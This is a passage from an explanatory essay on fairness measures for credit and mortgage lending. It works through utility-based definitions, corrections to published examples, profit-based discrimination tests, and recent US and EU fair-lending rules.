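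Defenders of equal opportunity reply that a gap would remain even if the bank predicted repayment perfectly and lent to everyone who would repay and nobody else. The comparison group would average 8 points and the protected group 6, because fewer of the protected group's members would repay. They hold that this lender has treated both groups fairly, and that closing the gap is up to whoever can change people's incomes and debts. On the whole-group view, the policy still leaves the protected group with less, so the lender has to justify it. The two views disagree about whom to include in the average, so no choice of utilities can settle the dispute.

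### A minimum instead of an average

An average can hide how gains and losses are distributed within a group. Suppose everyone in one group gains 1 point of utility, while in another 70% gain 10 points and 30% lose 20. Both groups average 1 point, but the loans seriously harm people only in the second group.

In *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (2023), Blandin and Kash set a minimum level of benefit that counts as a good outcome and require that the same share of each group reach it. They developed the framework from an earlier version, *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021). They also state a version that requires equal average benefit across groups. This version needs no minimum, but a few extreme outcomes may dominate the averages. They consider both versions workable and concentrate on the minimum, partly because it is easier to compare with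 the ordinary fairness criteria.

The choice of minimum can decide which group appears worse off, even when the utilities stay the same. At the example bank, if the minimum for a good outcome is avoiding default, a refusal counts as good, and 92% of the comparison group and 96% of the protected group have good outcomes. If the minimum is getting a loan and repaying it, the figures are 72% and 36%. The percentages also don't reflect how far below the minimum people fall, so doubling the harm of a default would change neither comparison.

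Blandin and Kash define equal opportunity similarly. An applicant is *qualified* if some available decision would be good for both the applicant and the lender. Among qualified applicants, the same share of each group must have a good outcome. When a good outcome means a repaid loan, the qualified applicants are those who would repay, as in the ordinary criterion. When a good outcome only requires avoiding default, everyone is qualified, because refusing a likely defaulter is good for both sides.

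The definition is most useful when a lender makes several decisions about the same person. In one example, people apply for two loans in a row. "Prime" applicants have a 70% probability of repaying the first loan and 80% for the second, while "subprime" applicants have probabilities of 60% and 70%. Two thirds of the minority group are subprime, compared with one third of the majority. A borrower gains 2 points from repaying, loses 1 from defaulting and gets 0 from a refusal. The lender gets 3 points from a repaid loan, 0 from a default and 2 from a refusal, so lending and refusing are worth the same to it when the probability of repayment is two thirds.

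Suppose the lender approves only prime applicants. Wen, Bastani and Topcu's earlier definition judges whether applicants are qualified by the first loan alone. Subprime applicants, at 60%, fall short, so excluding them counts as fair. But the lender could refuse them the first time and approve them the second. They would then gain 1.1 points on average, above the minimum of 1 that Blandin and Kash set for borrowers, and the lender would get 4.1, above its minimum of 4. Because this policy is available, both kinds of applicant are qualified. Approving only prime applicants therefore fails Blandin and Kash's definition, since only a third of the minority and two thirds of the majority reach the borrowers' minimum.

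### The German Credit experiment

Blandin and Kash tested the minimum-benefit version of demographic parity on 1,000 German loan records, a dataset that Hurlin and colleagues also used. Each record labels the applicant a good or bad credit risk. The dataset's cost table assigns 0 to a correct decision, 1 to refusing a good risk, and 5 to lending to a bad risk.

Blandin and Kash ran six algorithms, two ordinary and four designed to treat men and women more fairly. They measured each algorithm's average cost and three kinds of fairness, scoring each kind as the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so that 1 meant equality. The fairer algorithms appeared to have higher costs when fairness was measured by approval rates, either overall or among good risks. But the algorithms with lower costs were also fairer when fairness was measured by benefit, and Blandin and Kash concluded that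 no trade-off was necessary.

That conclusion depends on how they measured the borrower's benefit. They took it to be the lender's cost with the sign reversed, arguing that lender and applicant share the same incentives. Both want to avoid a default, but under this assumption a borrower who repays is only 1 point better off than if refused, while one who defaults is 5 points worse off. Lender and borrower therefore have the same break-even repayment probability, five in six or about 83%, and no applicant can want a loan that the lender would be right to refuse. Much of the argument about fair lending concerns people who badly want a loan and have, say, an 80% chance of repaying, yet the assumption implies that they would prefer a refusal.

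The minimum causes a second problem because Blandin and Kash set it at −1, so every outcome except default counts as good, including the refusal of someone who would have repaid. A lender that refused everyone would get a perfect fairness score. Because about 30% of the applicants in the data are bad risks, its average cost would be 0.7 per applicant, less than half the 1.5 for lending to everyone.

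The link between low cost and fairness thus comes partly from the values assigned to each outcome in the experiment. Defaults are the most expensive mistake for the lender and the only outcome that counts against a group. An algorithm that causes few defaults will therefore tend to cost the lender little and bring nearly everyone in both groups up to the minimum. The experiment shows that changing the measure of fairness can make an apparent trade-off disappear, but it is weak evidence that real lenders face no trade-off. The framework itself does not require shared incentives, since each side has its own values in the example with two loans.

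### Measuring happiness with each loan

Neither the four-outcome formula nor the German Credit experiment accounts for how much people borrow. Pichler and colleagues allow for this with a *happiness function*, which can depend on anything in the applicant's file as well as on the decision and the true outcome. They define a lender as fair if average happiness in the two groups differs by no more than $\varepsilon$. Unlike Fadina and Schmidt's utility difference, this measure treats a gap in either direction as unfair.

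They also give a method for meeting the definition, which takes an existing model's output and adjusts the probability of approval separately for each group. Average happiness and accuracy are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so finding the most accurate set of decisions within the permitted gap is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. The method requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which is a serious obstacle for lenders that leave protected attributes out of their models to comply with the law.

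In an artificial example, men request an average of $500,000 and women request $50,000 more, but half of each group deserves approval. An applicant's happiness equals the size of the loan they receive, or zero if they are rejected. Under equalized odds, women's average happiness is $25,384 higher than men's. Pichler and colleagues close this gap by constraining happiness directly, which reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point.

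The example shows that two groups can have equal rates but receive very different sums of money. It is less clear that the remedy is fair. If women ask for about 10% more than men, a lender that approves 50% of men can approve only about 45% of women if it is to equalize funding, even though the example assumes that the groups are equally creditworthy. If women need larger loans to buy the same thing, equal funding leaves more of them without it. The size of a loan is also a poor measure of how much it helps, because the borrower has to repay it.

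Their case study with a public loan-approval dataset uses a more detailed function. An approved applicant's happiness is the estimated return on the borrowed money minus the interest, and a refused applicant's is zero. The interest rate runs from 4% for credit scores of 750 and above to 18% for scores below 600. The return depends mainly on the purpose of the loan: 12% for education, 8% for a home, 4% for consolidating debts and 2% for a car. Applicants with a job, a higher degree or more than five years in their position get an extra point or two.

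The method by Pichler and colleagues was the most accurate when the happiness gap was close to zero, both on the data used to tune the adjustment and on new data, though no method reached exact equality on the new data. The comparison favours their method because all the methods were judged on happiness, while the others were designed for equal approval rates, equal accuracy or equalized odds.

A more basic flaw is that the function multiplies the interest by the length of the loan but counts the return only once. If the rates are annual, as they appear to be, an employed home buyer with a credit score of 720 gains 9% once but pays 6% every year, so any loan longer than 18 months leaves the buyer worse off. Even the best-placed applicant, who is employed and has a doctorate, long tenure, a top credit score and an education loan, loses after four years. Equalizing average happiness could then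 largely mean equalizing losses. The function also has no term for default, so it assigns the same happiness to a borrower who pays off a mortgage and one who loses the house.

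## A mortgage example, recalculated

Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example gives default its own value, which the happiness function left out. Like their college example, it shows that two groups with the same approval rate can fare differently. They conclude that the lender should correct this by approving fewer people from the protected group, but on their own figures it would have to approve more.

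### What each outcome is worth

A buyer with savings of 90,000 wants a house that costs 300,000 and applies for a mortgage of 210,000 to cover the rest. (The example names no currency.) Fadina and Schmidt value the possible outcomes in money after ten years:

| Outcome | Utility | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, repaid | 310,000 | The house has risen to 400,000, minus the 90,000 in savings |
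| Mortgage, default | 160,000 | A forced sale brings in 250,000 on average, minus the 90,000 in savings |
| No mortgage | 190,000 | 90,000 in savings plus 200,000 in earnings, minus 100,000 in rent |

Compared with being refused a mortgage, a buyer who defaults is 30,000 worse off and a buyer who repays is 120,000 better off. If $r$ is the chance of repayment, a mortgage is worth $160{,}000 + 150{,}000\,r$ to the buyer on average, which equals the 190,000 value of a refusal when $r$ is 20%. Anyone with a higher chance of repaying gains from a mortgage on average.

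### Equal approval, unequal utility

The lender approves 80% of each group. Among approved borrowers, 95% of the comparison group and 90% of the protected group repay. Out of every 100 applicants in the comparison group, 76 therefore repay, 4 default and 20 get no mortgage. In the protected group the numbers are 72, 8 and 20. The expected utilities are

$$E_0[U] = 0.76 \times 310{,}000 + 0.04 \times 160{,}000 + 0.20 \times 190{,}000 = 280{,}000$$

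$$E_1[U] = 0.72 \times 310{,}000 + 0.08 \times 160{,}000 + 0.20 \times 190{,}000 = 274{,}000$$

The utility difference is 6,000 per applicant, even though demographic parity holds exactly. It arises because four more people in every hundred default in the protected group, and each defaulter ends up 150,000 worse off than if they had repaid.

The result is sensitive to the repayment rates. At an approval rate of 80%, each percentage point of difference between the groups' repayment rates adds 1,200 to the utility difference. If each rate could be wrong by one point, the true utility difference could be anywhere from 3,600 to 8,400. Fadina and Schmidt therefore recommend calculating an upper bound from confidence intervals. But their formula assumes that none of the utility gaps is negative, and here the gap between default and refusal is −30,000, so a lender would have to work out the worst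 case directly, as above.

Fadina and Schmidt's example realistically assumes that the two groups repay at different rates, but its assumption that they are approved at the same rate is less realistic. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) begin *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* by observing that Black Americans are substantially more likely than White Americans both to have a mortgage application rejected and to default. They apply six definitions of fairness to this market, and their conclusions differ markedly by definition. If the lender in Fadina and Schmidt's example approved only 70% of the protected group, and 90% of those approved still repaid, the utility difference would rise from 6,000 to 16,500.

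### Why a 60% approval rate would not close the gap

Fadina and Schmidt take the repayment rates as given and look for an approval rate that would make the groups equal. Because all refusals are worth the same, the middle term of the utility-difference formula is zero. Let $p_R$ be the share of the protected group that gets a mortgage and repays it, and $a$ the group's approval rate. Then

$$UD = 150{,}000\,(0.76 - p_R) - 30{,}000\,(0.8 - a)$$

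They leave $p_R$ at 0.72, so the first term stays at 6,000. Solving for $a$ gives 60%. (The equation in the paper has 60,000 instead of 6,000, but the 60% comes from the correct number.) They call it "quite surprising" that a lower approval rate helps the protected group.

$p_R$ cannot stay at 0.72. If the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants, at most 60 can repay, but the calculation requires 72.

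The mistake is easy to make because approvals and repaid loans appear in separate terms, so one can be changed on paper without the other. But lowering $a$ alone assumes that every mortgage the lender withdraws would have ended in default. Each withdrawal then saves 30,000, and 20 withdrawals per 100 applicants save the necessary 6,000 per applicant. Only 8 of the 80 approved applicants default, so there are not 20 such mortgages to withdraw.

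If 90% of approved borrowers still repay after the cut, 54 of every 100 applicants repay, 6 default and 40 get no mortgage. The protected group's expected utility falls to 253,000, and the utility difference rises from 6,000 to 27,000. If a lender with perfect foresight withdrew mortgages from all 8 defaulters and from 12 people who would have repaid, the difference would still rise to 18,000.

The best way to reduce the protected group's approvals would be to refuse exactly the 8 people who would default and approve the other 72. The group would then gain 8% of 30,000, or 2,400 per applicant, but the utility difference would still be 3,600. No reduction in the group's approvals can therefore close the gap at these utilities. The lender could close it only by levelling down, which would mean approving about 74.7% of the comparison group instead of 80%.

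Fadina and Schmidt avoid this problem in their college example, where the share of applicants who graduate rises and falls with the admission rate. Their revised paper still gives the 60% figure for mortgages.

### How far approval would have to rise

When the repaid share moves with the approval rate, $p_R$ is $0.9a$ and the equation becomes

$$UD = 150{,}000\,(0.76 - 0.9a) - 30{,}000\,(0.8 - a) = 90{,}000 - 105{,}000\,a$$

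The difference is zero when $a$ is about 85.7%. An approved borrower in the protected group has an expected utility of 295,000, which is 105,000 more than a refused applicant has. To make up 6,000 per applicant, the lender therefore needs about 5.7 more approvals per 100 applicants, which gives the same value of $a$.

This figure assumes that the new borrowers repay as often as the existing ones. They probably would not, because a lender that ranks applicants by risk has already approved the safest. The required approval rate depends on how often the new borrowers repay:

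| Share of new borrowers who repay | Average gain from each new mortgage | Approval rate that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 105,000 | 85.7% |
| 70% | 75,000 | 88.0% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 93.3% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 100% |
| 30% | 15,000 | None; 3,000 remains if the lender approves everyone |
| 20% | 0 | None; 6,000 remains |

Whenever changing the approval rate can close the gap between the groups, the rate has to rise. If the new borrowers have between a 20% and a 40% chance of repaying, the extra mortgages help them on average, but the lender runs out of applicants before the gap closes. Below 20%, applicants are better off on average if the lender refuses them.

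These approvals could be very expensive for the lender. At a repayment rate of 50%, it would make 13.3 extra mortgages per 100 applicants, and about 6.7 of them would default. The utility difference leaves out that cost, so the calculation gives the approval rate that would make the groups equal but doesn't show whether a lender should adopt it.

### The savings count twice

The value of a refusal also needs correcting, from 190,000 to 100,000, to make it comparable with the values of a repaid mortgage and a default. Those two values subtract the buyer's 90,000 in savings, so they measure the buyer's gain over ten years. The value of a refusal adds the same 90,000, so it measures everything the person owns at the end.

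This makes a default 60,000 better than a refusal, so every applicant would now gain from a mortgage, even one who was certain to default. The utility difference under equal approval stays the same, because refusals are equally common in both groups. The approval rate that closes the gap falls slightly, from 85.7% to 83.1%. Refusing exactly the 8 defaulters would now hurt them and widen the utility difference from 6,000 to 10,800.

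It is hard to believe that default is better than renting for everyone. Default looks mild here because Fadina and Schmidt assume that even defaulters earn about enough over the ten years to cover the mortgage, so defaulters keep nearly all the proceeds of the sale. If they fell more than 60,000 short, they would again be worse off than if the lender had refused them. The figures also leave out the distress of losing a home and the difficulty of getting credit afterwards. The example is therefore poor evidence about whether risky applicants are better off without a mortgage. The corrected figure does strengthen the argument against cutting approvals to 60%, because refused applicants lose more.

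### Making default less harmful

Fadina and Schmidt's other recommendation, to soften the consequences of default, holds up better. With the approval and repayment rates in the example, the utility difference is

$$UD = 0.04 \times (310{,}000 - U_D)$$

where $U_D$ is the value of a default. Anything that raises $U_D$ narrows the gap, because it helps 8 people in every 100 in the protected group and only 4 in the comparison group. A lender might, for example, give borrowers who fall behind enough time to sell the house themselves, instead of forcing a quick sale at a low price.

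The next table shows how much the sale matters. It keeps Fadina and Schmidt's value of 190,000 for a refusal and assumes any new borrowers repay 90% of the time.

| What the borrower keeps from the sale | Value of a default | Utility difference at equal approval | Approval rate that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 210,000 | 4,000 | 83.6% |
| 250,000 (the example) | 160,000 | 6,000 | 85.7% |
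| 200,000 | 110,000 | 8,000 | 88.0% |
| Nothing | −90,000 | 16,000 | 100% |

The first and third rows show the good and bad sales that Fadina and Schmidt average to get 250,000. Moving from the bad sale to the good one halves the utility difference and reduces the number of extra mortgages the lender would need to make, so the two remedies work well together.

Making defaults less harmful cannot by itself eliminate the utility difference while approval rates are equal and repayment rates differ. A default would have to be worth 310,000, as much as a repaid mortgage. The lender could eliminate the difference by helping only defaulters in the protected group, with 75,000 each, but it would then treat people in the same trouble differently because of their group. Helping more borrowers repay would address the cause directly. Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that this matters for fairness but treat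 the repayment rates as fixed in the example.

They also sketch a more general model, adapted from Robert Merton's 1974 model of company debt, in which the chance of default depends on the borrower's future wealth, which is normally distributed. If that wealth is less than the debt, the borrower defaults and has to sell the house for less than its full value. If the sale and the borrower's wealth together cover the debt, the borrower keeps what is left. Otherwise the borrower loses the initial savings and the bank takes a loss.

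In the mortgage example, the debt is 200,000, the house is worth 400,000, and a forced sale loses 20% of that value. The borrower's future wealth averages 220,000 with a standard deviation of 30,000, so the chance of default is 25%. The bank has almost no risk of loss, because a forced sale would bring in 320,000, far more than the debt.

Fadina and Schmidt report 256,000 for repayment and 54,000 for default, and take this as a sign that default can mean a severe loss. But both figures are already multiplied by the probability of each outcome. Dividing by those probabilities gives an average of about 343,000 for borrowers who repay and 212,000 for those who default. A refusal is worth 210,000 by their formula, though they print 220,000. Default is much worse than repayment but about as good as a refusal, even before correcting for the savings, which this model also counts twice.

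The model can separate the effect of default from the effect of being poorer. Suppose the protected group's average future wealth is 10,000 lower and the lender approves everyone. The group's chance of default rises from 25% to 37%, and the utility difference is about 19,400. Of this, 10,000 is the difference in wealth itself, and the other 9,400 comes from more frequent forced sales. If a forced sale lost 10% of the house's value instead of 20%, the utility difference would fall to about 14,700. If it lost nothing, only the 10,000 difference in wealth would remain.

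## The case for judging the lender's treatment of risk

In the mortgage model, about half of the utility difference came from the protected group's lower wealth, which the lender did not cause. If fairness means treating equal risks equally, the lender is responsible only for its own conduct. It should estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and hold everyone to the same standard. On this view, a lender that does both is not at fault if one group still fares worse.

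The example bank meets this test because its scores are calibrated and it uses one cutoff for everyone. To satisfy equal opportunity, it would have to approve 45 protected-group applicants who score 40% while refusing all 20 comparison-group applicants with the same score. Those 20 could reasonably ask why equally risky people got loans. A single cutoff avoids that complaint, and it doesn't require anyone to quantify the harm of a default.

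### Becker's test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test of whether a lender holds everyone to one standard. He developed the idea in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) and applied it to banks in a 1993 magazine article. A lender prejudiced against a group rejects some applicants from that group who would have been profitable. Those it accepts have met a stricter standard, so its riskiest loans to them earn more than its riskiest loans to other borrowers. Unusually high profits on a group's marginal loans are therefore a sign of discrimination against that group.

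Unlike an audit of equal opportunity, this test requires only the records of loans that the lender made.

The difficulty is that Becker's argument concerns marginal applicants, while averages are much easier to compute. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true risk, charges everyone the same interest rate and approves anyone whose risk of default is 10% or less. These applicants qualify:

| Risk of default | Comparison group | Protected group |
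|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 50 |
| 8% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 |

If the lender approves all these applicants, 6% of the comparison group's borrowers default and 7% of the protected group's. An auditor who looked only at default rates might conclude that the lender had been lenient with the protected group, although the cutoff was the same for everyone. If the lender instead discriminates by refusing anyone in the protected group with a risk above 8%, both groups default at 6% and the lender appears fair. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*, because the average default rate includes many borrowers whose risk is well below the cutoff.

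Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, reduce the problem by studying loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's risk. Take a one-year loan on which the lender recovers nothing after a default. If $d$ is the chance of default and $i$ the interest rate, the lender's expected return is

$$(1-d)(1+i) - 1$$

To earn 8%, the lender must charge 10.2% to a borrower with a 2% risk, 17.4% to one with an 8% risk and 20% to one with a 10% risk. If its estimates are right, every loan has an expected return of 8%, so the average expected return in any group is the same as that on the marginal loan, however the risks are distributed.

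Errors in the lender's risk estimates change its return. Suppose the lender charges 20% to people it believes have a 10% risk of default. If 12% of them default, it earns only 5.6%, and the borrowers have paid less than their risk warranted. If 8% default, it earns 10.4%, and the borrowers have paid too much.

The argument assumes that the lender doesn't demand a higher return on riskier loans, and that competition keeps it from charging some borrowers more just because they are less likely to shop around. If the second assumption fails, the test may still be useful, because a fairness audit ought to detect when a lender overcharges people who don't compare offers.

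### Returns on 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues applied the test to 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 on a large US online lending platform, where software made every approval and pricing decision. Outside the mortgage market, the law generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, so the platform estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names. Someone with an estimated 70% probability of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower.

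Coots and colleagues combined each group's loans into one stream of monthly payments and calculated its *internal rate of return*, the annual rate at which the discounted repayments equal the sum lent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. They conclude from the lower returns that the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable terms.

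The gaps are modest. On a $10,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, they total $100 to $180 between Black borrowers and the other groups, and about $130 between men and women, by a rough calculation.

The platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, whether measured by the platform's own targets or by the share of lent money it lost. Its pricing policy should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than the others. The lower returns from these groups could have had an innocent explanation if their borrowers had been unusually safe, because the platform would then have aimed to earn less from them.

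Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers. To check, Coots and colleagues estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. They used accepted loans to fit a model that predicts returns, then applied it to approved applicants in a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. The same groups were less profitable in these estimates. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the return on a loan that an applicant turned down, but it does not support the shopping explanation.

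The most likely cause is error in the platform's risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk score but supplied the score's inputs, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on them, without race or gender. The model's predictions matched actual default rates for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's own prices suggest the same errors, since among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women a little less often than men.

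A model can make such errors without any prejudice in its design. If two groups differ in something that affects repayment but is missing from the file, such as having relatives who can help in an emergency, members of the two groups with identical files will have different risks. Coots and colleagues cite research that finds similar errors in ordinary consumer credit scores and in scores for minority-owned businesses, so the platform is probably not unusual.

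When Coots and colleagues added the estimates of race and gender to their model, its predictions became accurate for every group. They then estimated how the platform's decisions would change if it used the corrected risks:

| Group | Change in approval rate, in percentage points | Change in average interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | About −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 | Almost none |
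| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | Almost none |

The correction should narrow the gaps in returns, though the study does not recalculate the returns to confirm this. Women would benefit mainly from more approvals, because their average rate would hardly change.

Two features of the data make the results less certain. Estimating race partly from where people live can confuse the effect of race with the effect of neighbourhood. If everyone in a mostly Black district had trouble repaying, this method would attribute much of the lost profit to Black borrowers. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they assigned each person to the most likely group, but that approach relies on the same estimates of race. The loans also ran through the pandemic. If job losses in 2020 fell more heavily on some groups, part of the gap reflects events that no lender could have accounted for when pricing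 loans in 2019.

### How a favoured group can be worse off

The platform favours Black borrowers by the returns test. The same policy could still put them at a disadvantage by a utility test, and correcting the error could make that disadvantage larger.

Take the one-year loan again, for $10,000. The lender believes that everyone has a 10% risk and charges 20%, or $2,000. In the protected group the true risk is 12%. Suppose the money is worth $4,000 to a borrower who repays, before interest, and a default leaves the borrower $5,000 worse off than a refusal. The average gain per borrower is then

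$$\text{comparison group: } 0.90 \times 2{,}000 - 0.10 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}300$$

$$\text{protected group: } 0.88 \times 2{,}000 - 0.12 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}160$$

The lender earns 5.6% on the protected group and 8% on the other group, so by its own accounts it is subsidizing the protected group. Yet the protected group is $140 worse off per borrower, because more of its members default. If the lender learns the true risk and raises the protected group's rate to 22.7%, it earns 8% on both groups and passes the returns test, but the protected group's average gain falls to $920 and the utility difference between the groups grows from $140 to $380.

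The same reversal can occur with gender. Women on the platform paid higher rates than their risk warranted, and they defaulted less often than men paying the same rate. If a default is equally bad for everyone and a repaid loan equally good, women with loans were better off on average than men paying the same rate.

These comparisons cover only people who got loans. The full utility difference also depends on each group's approval rate, which can't be inferred from the returns, and on the utility of being refused. Raising Black borrowers' average rate by 0.8 points would leave those who still got loans worse off. The accompanying cut in approvals would harm people only if loans near the cutoff help the borrower.

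The disagreement between the tests is about responsibility. Defenders of the returns test can accept every number in the example and reply that the remaining $380 comes from a difference in risk that the lender did not create. They would add that if society wants to compensate people for this difference, taxpayers should pay, not whichever lender happens to receive the application. Hellman's idea of compounding injustice partly answers this argument where the extra risk results from earlier mistreatment, but it does not show how much of the cost the lender should bear.

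### When credit files contain less information

A single standard for all applicants is harder to defend when lenders know less about some of them than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores are less precise for historically under-served groups, including ethnic minorities. This is mainly because these applicants' credit reports often contain little history, and much less because the scoring model leaves out group membership. In their model of the US mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

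The example bank shows why precision matters. Suppose the protected group's files held too little information to distinguish its 40 applicants with scores of 90% from its 60 with scores of 40%. The bank could then do no better than give everyone the group's average, 60%. That score would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 would repay, but it falls below the 70% cutoff. The bank would refuse everyone, including the 40 it now approves, and the group's average gain would drop from 2.8 points to zero.

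Thin files would raise approvals in the comparison group. Its average score of 80% is above the cutoff, so the bank would approve all 100 applicants. Imprecise data thus excludes people mainly in groups whose average is below the cutoff, because good applicants in those groups cannot stand out.

A lender can learn which applicants with thin files will repay only by getting better information about individuals, such as records of rent payments, or by lending to some of them and seeing who repays. Adding race to the model cannot identify them, though it could correct the model on the lending platform, which was wrong about a group on average.

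The example also exposes a weakness in any test based on calibration. A bank that had full files on the protected group but deliberately ignored them would give everyone the same score of 60%. Its scores would be calibrated and its cutoff uniform, and there would be no loans to compare in Becker's test. Coots and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own test. A lender could refuse some minority applicants at random and offer the rest normal terms, and its returns would still look fair.

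The view must therefore also require a lender to use the information it has. It is less clear whether a lender must also pay for information it lacks. Someone who thinks so is closer to the position of Hardt and colleagues, who want the lender to bear the cost of its own uncertainty.

### US law on credit models

American law has drawn on this view more than on any of its rivals. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) describe the law's two main doctrines in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* covers neutral policies with unequal effects. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff first identifies a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender may then show a legitimate business need for the policy. If it does, the plaintiff can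 still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

Unequal approval rates alone are usually not enough to win a lending discrimination case. Kumar and colleagues explain that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. In a 2008 mortgage case, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" could excuse higher prices for African American borrowers. A lender could therefore defend a gap that reflected risk, but could not use that defence for a gap in returns that remained after accounting for risk. These standards don't require a court to consider how much a loan helped or harmed the borrower.

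The two doctrines can conflict. The platform's mispricing of loans to women might count as disparate impact, but the obvious correction, adding gender to the model, would be disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues present their corrected model only as an illustration because using it would be illegal.

Since then, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its first argument in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is based on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Bureau argues that these words cover a lender's reasons but not effects. It contrasts them with the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court relied on that phrase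 in 2015 when it held that the housing law covers disparate impact.

Most of the about 64,500 comments the Bureau received opposed the change. Opponents had several good legal arguments. A 1976 Senate report described courts as free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. In the same 2015 case, the Supreme Court also applied disparate impact to the housing law's section on mortgage lending, whose wording is much closer to that of the credit law. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained that part of its decision. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under the credit law itself.

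The Bureau also makes a policy argument that resembles the moral case for one standard. It worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal effects will start to consider race or sex when they design their policies. But Rouzer points out that the old rule banned only practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, so a lender whose cutoff accurately tracked risk already had a defence.

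The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies had sued in Washington in May, five months before the National Urban League did, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

For now, the change matters most for loans unrelated to housing. Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in credit cards, car finance and personal loans. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied makes personal loans. Their test was designed to detect disparate impact, which the Bureau no longer recognizes as discrimination in that market, although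 private plaintiffs can still argue in court that the law prohibits it.

### Why lenders cannot simply set a cutoff for each group

The main legal obstacle to equalizing utility is the ban on disparate treatment, which would remain even if the courts struck down the Bureau's new rule on disparate impact. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, the lender had to raise the protected group's approval rate from 80% to at least 85.7% to close the gap. The direct way to do that is to lower the group's cutoff, but two applicants with identical files would then get different answers because of their race or sex, which is disparate treatment. The same objection applies to the group-specific cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues used to achieve equal opportunity.

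The Act makes an exception for *special purpose credit programs*, which offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. Under the earlier version of Regulation B, a company needed a written plan and had to aim the program at people who, by its usual standards, would probably be refused or offered worse terms. It could then restrict the program to applicants who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. Such a program was the closest lenders could legally come to a separate cutoff for one group.

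That route is now largely closed to companies. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer define these programs by race, colour, national origin or sex. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer the programs, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

A lender that wants to narrow a utility gap can still change how it treats all its customers. It can make default less harmful for every borrower, as in the mortgage example, or collect better information about people with little credit history. It can also run a program for applicants with small savings, as long as it isn't using savings as a stand-in for race. These measures are less precise than a separate cutoff and may cost more for the same reduction in the gap, but they don't require the lender to treat two people in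 the same position differently.

### European rules

European Union law also forbids both direct discrimination and neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage. Directives adopted in 2000 and 2004 apply these bans to race and sex in the supply of services. Such a neutral practice is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Accuracy alone does not justify using sex directly as a factor. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different prices.

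The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use credit-scoring systems. Developers must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, whereas American lenders usually have to guess race from names and addresses. The Act prescribes no measure of fairness, so a lender could examine its system for unequal approval rates, unequal returns or unequal utility.

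The Act originally required these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and similar uses.

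## The case for raising welfare instead of equalizing it

A lender that measures the utility gap between its groups must still decide what to do about it. The example bank's groups gain averages of 5.6 and 2.8 points. With its present model and loans, the bank could equalize these averages only by levelling down, for instance by refusing 40 people in the comparison group who each have a 90% chance of repaying. Many people who agree that borrowers' utility is what matters would object, because they want to raise utility, perhaps with special concern for the worse-off group, and see no value in closing the gap for its own sake.

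### Four rules for comparing policies

Suppose the bank has two alternatives to its current policy. It could refuse the 40 people, which would leave both groups at 2.8. Or it could move its debt advisers from branches that mostly serve the comparison group to branches that mostly serve the protected group. Assume that this would lower the comparison group's average to 4.2 and raise the protected group's to 3.5. With $u_0$ and $u_1$ for the two averages, and groups of equal size, four rules rank the policies as follows:

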